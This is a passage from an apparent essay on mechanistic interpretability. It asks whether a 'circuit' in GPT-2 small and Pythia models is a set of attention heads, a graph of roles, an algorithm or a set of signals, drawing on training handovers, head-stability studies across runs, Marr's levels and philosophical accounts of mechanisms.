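For the first case, suppose a researcher swaps all the parameters of (10,0), a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, with those of (10,3), which is not in the circuit. The model's output stays the same for every input, because a layer sums the outputs of its heads and the order doesn't affect the sum. But the published list of 26 heads is now wrong, and the correct list has an overlap of 25/27, or 0.93, with it. Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so with 12 layers there are about $10^{104}$ versions of GPT-2 small that differ only in how their heads are numbered.

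Every training update changes the parameters of every head, so we identify a head across checkpoints by its number, such as (4,6). This is a problem for someone who thinks a circuit is a set of heads and replies that the name-mover has only moved to a different number. That reply identifies a head by its parameters and treats its number as just a label. Someone who holds this view would have to identify heads by their parameters when they trade places and by their numbers when they learn.

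The second case resembles the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. Suppose a model has name-movers A, B and C, and training replaces A with D, then B with E, then C with F. Each circuit shares two of four distinct heads with the next, an overlap of 0.5, but the first and last have no heads in common. There have been four circuits if a circuit is a list of heads, but only one if a circuit can remain the same while its heads change.

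The graph of roles stays the same only if each new head has the same connections as the old one. This is doubtful for the successor heads in Pythia-160m, because (11,0) is in the last layer. If later heads used the successor signal from (5,9), the graph lost a connection when (11,0) took over.

Gradual replacement may also help preserve the signals. If a new S-inhibition head starts working while the old name-movers are still in place, it has to write a signal they can already read. If every head changed at once, the model could adopt a new signal. Over a long training run, though, the heads that write a signal and the heads that read it could slowly change together. None of the studies of handovers tested this.

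In the third case, a researcher ablates the three name-movers in GPT-2 small and the model still prefers "Mary". Wang and colleagues included the backup heads in their circuit, so by their definition other parts of the same circuit take over. If a circuit is the smallest subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, the ablation creates a new one, because the damaged model needs heads that the intact model didn't. The algorithm's three steps still describe what happens. The graph of roles fits less well, because part of the recovery comes from negative name-movers suppressing "Mary" less, not from heads that copy the name. The S-inhibition signal should be unaffected, since the heads that send it come before the ablated ones.

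### Heads in separate training runs

Two models that differ only in their random starting parameters have no shared history, so head (9,6) in one corresponds to no particular head in the other. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well researchers can still match heads between such models. They trained 1,210 models across 26 designs with a structure like GPT-2's. Twenty-four of the designs had two, four or eight layers, with 50 training runs each, and the other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with five runs each.

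To match the heads, they compared attention weights on 100 prompts. For head *i* in run *m*, the stability is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\ \max_j\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_i^{m}, A_j^{n}\big)$$

where *N* is the number of runs, $A_i^m$ is the head's table of attention weights, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity between two such tables, averaged over the prompts. The maximum picks the most similar head in the same layer of run *n*. If the best match for a head is 0.9 in one other run and 0.7 in a second, its stability is 0.8.

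In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the eight-layer and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most heads still matched one at a similar depth. If the pattern holds for the circuit in GPT-2 small, its induction and S-inhibition heads would be the hardest to find again in a new run, because they are between 50% and 75% of the way through the model and the name-mover heads come later.

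Bali and colleagues also ablated each head and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy. They conclude that circuits may not be as universal as the models' similar performance suggests. They also conclude that a circuit nobody has checked in several training runs could be specific to a single run.

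This conclusion applies mainly to circuits as particular components. The stability score compares where heads attend, not what they write. In GPT-2 small, the name-mover (10,0) and the negative name-mover (10,7) have opposite effects on the logit for "Mary", but both attend mainly to that name, so their attention on these sentences would look alike. Heads with a low score could still have the same role. For example, two name-movers could behave alike on the indirect object task and differently on the 100 general prompts. A match is also easier to find in early and late layers, where Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same model resemble one another more.

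The residual stream was more stable across runs than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that doesn't change when one set of vectors is rotated, which matters because each run can store the same information along different directions. The result is only weak evidence that signals persist when heads don't. The scores for the heads and the stream are on different scales, and similarity across the whole stream doesn't show that any particular signal, such as the one from S-inhibition heads, is present in both runs.

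The optimizer also affected stability. Bali and colleagues trained half of the designs with Adam, a standard optimizer, and half with AdamW, a version with a separate weight decay step. AdamW made heads more stable in the deeper models and in those without MLPs, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. Weight decay, among other pressures, might also move a role between heads during a single run, but these results can't show whether it does because they compare only finished models.

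### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which researchers can describe a system that processes information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies them to neural networks:

| Level | What it describes | Indirect object task |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | The goal, as a mapping from inputs to outputs | Output the name that occurs once |
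| Representations and algorithms | How the system represents inputs and outputs, and the steps between them | Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other |
| Implementation | How a physical or software medium realizes the level above | (9,6), (9,9), (10,0) and the other heads |

In Marr's scheme, particular heads belong to the implementation level. The algorithm and the signals belong to the middle level, which covers algorithms and representations. A graph of roles lies between these two levels, since it specifies types of component but not particular ones.

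Researchers use the word "circuit" in several ways, partly because their experiments act on components while their claims are about algorithms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes mechanistic interpretability as aiming at the algorithmic level. But a researcher supports a claim about the algorithm by ablating heads, and "the circuit" can refer to either the heads or the algorithm.

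Marr's levels are harder to apply to a trained network than to a program that someone wrote. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that without some interpretation, the only representations a researcher can identify are the network's vectors, and the only algorithm is the full calculation from input to output. The three steps of the indirect object algorithm are one such interpretation, which researchers proposed and tested.

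Multiple realizability is the philosophical idea that one higher-level description can be true of systems that differ at a lower level. Bechtel and Mundale criticized this idea in debates about minds and brains. Sun and Toneva give a version of it for neural networks. They count a set of parameters as an implementation of an algorithm if the algorithm accurately describes the resulting network, given a set of allowed maps between the algorithm and the network. They then measure the distance between the two most different implementations, which they call the compression.

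Compression is zero if the description is the circuit itself and only one map is allowed, and highest if the description gives only the model's answers and any map is allowed. The handover in Pythia-160m can count as a new implementation of the same algorithm only if the description is compressed enough to cover both sets of heads. We then need experiments to determine whether that description is true at both checkpoints.

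### Mechanisms and their parts

Philosophers who study biological explanation offer another way to connect the components with what they do. *Explanation*, a paper on mechanisms in the life sciences, defines a mechanism partly by its parts and their operations. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define it as a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon.

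The main example in Craver and colleagues' work is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons pass a signal through other neurons to the muscles, and the mechanism consists of the entities and activities that contribute to backing up. Craver and colleagues stress that a mechanism is always for something the worm does, not for the worm itself. By the same reasoning, a circuit in Pythia-160m is always a circuit for a task. Head (4,6) was still in the model after 30 billion tokens, but once it stopped moving names, it was no longer part of this mechanism as a name-mover.

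Craver and colleagues also discuss a test of whether something is a part. It has three conditions, which head (9,9) in GPT-2 small illustrates:

1. The entity is inside the system. Head (9,9) is one of the model's heads.
2. Some change to the entity's activity changes the phenomenon. Patching (9,9) lowers the logit difference.
3. Some change to the phenomenon changes the entity's activity. Giving the model a sentence to complete makes (9,9) attend to the indirect object.

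Critics objected that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts, and Craver and colleagues revised the test to address this. They treat passing the revised test as sufficient evidence that something is a part, not as a definition of what a part is.

The conditions apply "in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", so whether a backup head counts as part of the circuit depends on what researchers want to explain. A dormant backup contributes little when the intact model answers "Mary" and is barely a part of that circuit, but the backups are central to explaining why the model still answers "Mary" after researchers ablate the name-movers. Wang and colleagues put both kinds of head in one circuit, so their list covers both explanations.

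This view also limits how far an explanation can leave components out. Craver argues in *When mechanistic models explain* that reproducing a system's behaviour isn't enough to explain it, because an explanation's components must correspond to real ones. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but they don't explain how most people multiply. He allows explanations to omit detail, and calls such abstract descriptions schemata. A graph of roles is one such schema, and it can be true of many checkpoints as long as real heads fill the roles at each one.

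Craver also warns about filler terms such as "inhibit" and "encode", which name an activity without explaining how it happens. The label "S-inhibition head" would be a filler term if researchers knew only that ablating the head made the name-movers attend to the wrong name. With their account of channels, Merullo and colleagues explain part of the mechanism. They show the direction in which an S-inhibition head writes and how position along that direction determines which name the model avoids.

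### The case for components

The main argument for the literal reading is that researchers ablate, edit and monitor particular heads, and they can't work out where to intervene from the algorithm alone. Craver similarly values explanations in general because they show how a system would respond to changes, which makes it easier to control. Merullo and colleagues' edits, for example, removed one of 64 pieces from one matrix in one head, so they had to know which piece and which head to edit.

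Merullo and colleagues also used the S-inhibition heads to improve the model on a different task. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model must produce the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows. They set the output of three pieces, from heads (7,9) and (8,6), to values that depended on the position of the right answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that the channel matters, but it isn't a usable repair because the researchers had to know the right answer's position in advance.

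Monitoring also depends on particular components. Suppose a developer tracks how Pythia-1b handles subject–verb agreement by recording the output of L15 H7, the main head early in training. After L13 H7 takes over, the monitor would still produce numbers, so the developer might not notice that they were no longer informative.

But some interventions don't need a particular head. Merullo and colleagues also changed which name the model avoided by adding a vector directly to the residual stream at the position of a name, just before the S-inhibition heads read it. This kind of intervention depends on the direction and the heads that read it, so it could keep working after training replaced the heads that write it. Yao and colleagues found that a single direction carries grammatical number in Pythia-1b, which would allow a similar test. A researcher could train that direction on the finished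 model, then check at which earlier checkpoints changing it still switched the verb.

### Reusing a circuit analysis after more training

If a circuit is a set of heads, an analysis is valid only for the checkpoint it came from. Before relying on the analysis at a later checkpoint, a researcher should at least ablate the listed heads again. This takes little compute and can show that an old head has lost its effect, but not which head has replaced it. It can also miss a new head that contributes to the same computation.

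If a circuit is a graph of roles, a researcher can keep the roles fixed and search for the heads that now fill them. Tigges and colleagues did this at each checkpoint, using role scores and path patching. If no heads qualify for a role, or if the qualifying heads account for much less of the effect than before, the graph may no longer describe the model. The graph could also be out of date without the search revealing it, for example when a single ratio combines name-mover and copy-suppression heads and the mix of the two shifts.

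If a circuit is an algorithm, its predictions about behaviour carry over to later checkpoints. A model that uses the algorithm for the indirect object task should make more errors when both names occur twice, and a researcher can check this at a new checkpoint without looking inside the model. The check is useful but weak, because a different algorithm could produce the same errors. Tigges and colleagues suggest that analyses still apply after additional training, which is most plausible if a circuit is an algorithm or a graph of roles.

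If a circuit is a set of signals, a researcher can take a direction from the old checkpoint and test whether changing it still has the same effect in the new one. Prakash and colleagues' work on fine-tuning provides some evidence that signals can last. They patched the output of the fine-tuned models' heads into the original Llama-7B, which could use it, so fine-tuning had kept the signal's format largely intact. Researchers could run the same experiment on Pythia checkpoints from before and after a handover, by patching the new head's output into the older model in place of the old head's.
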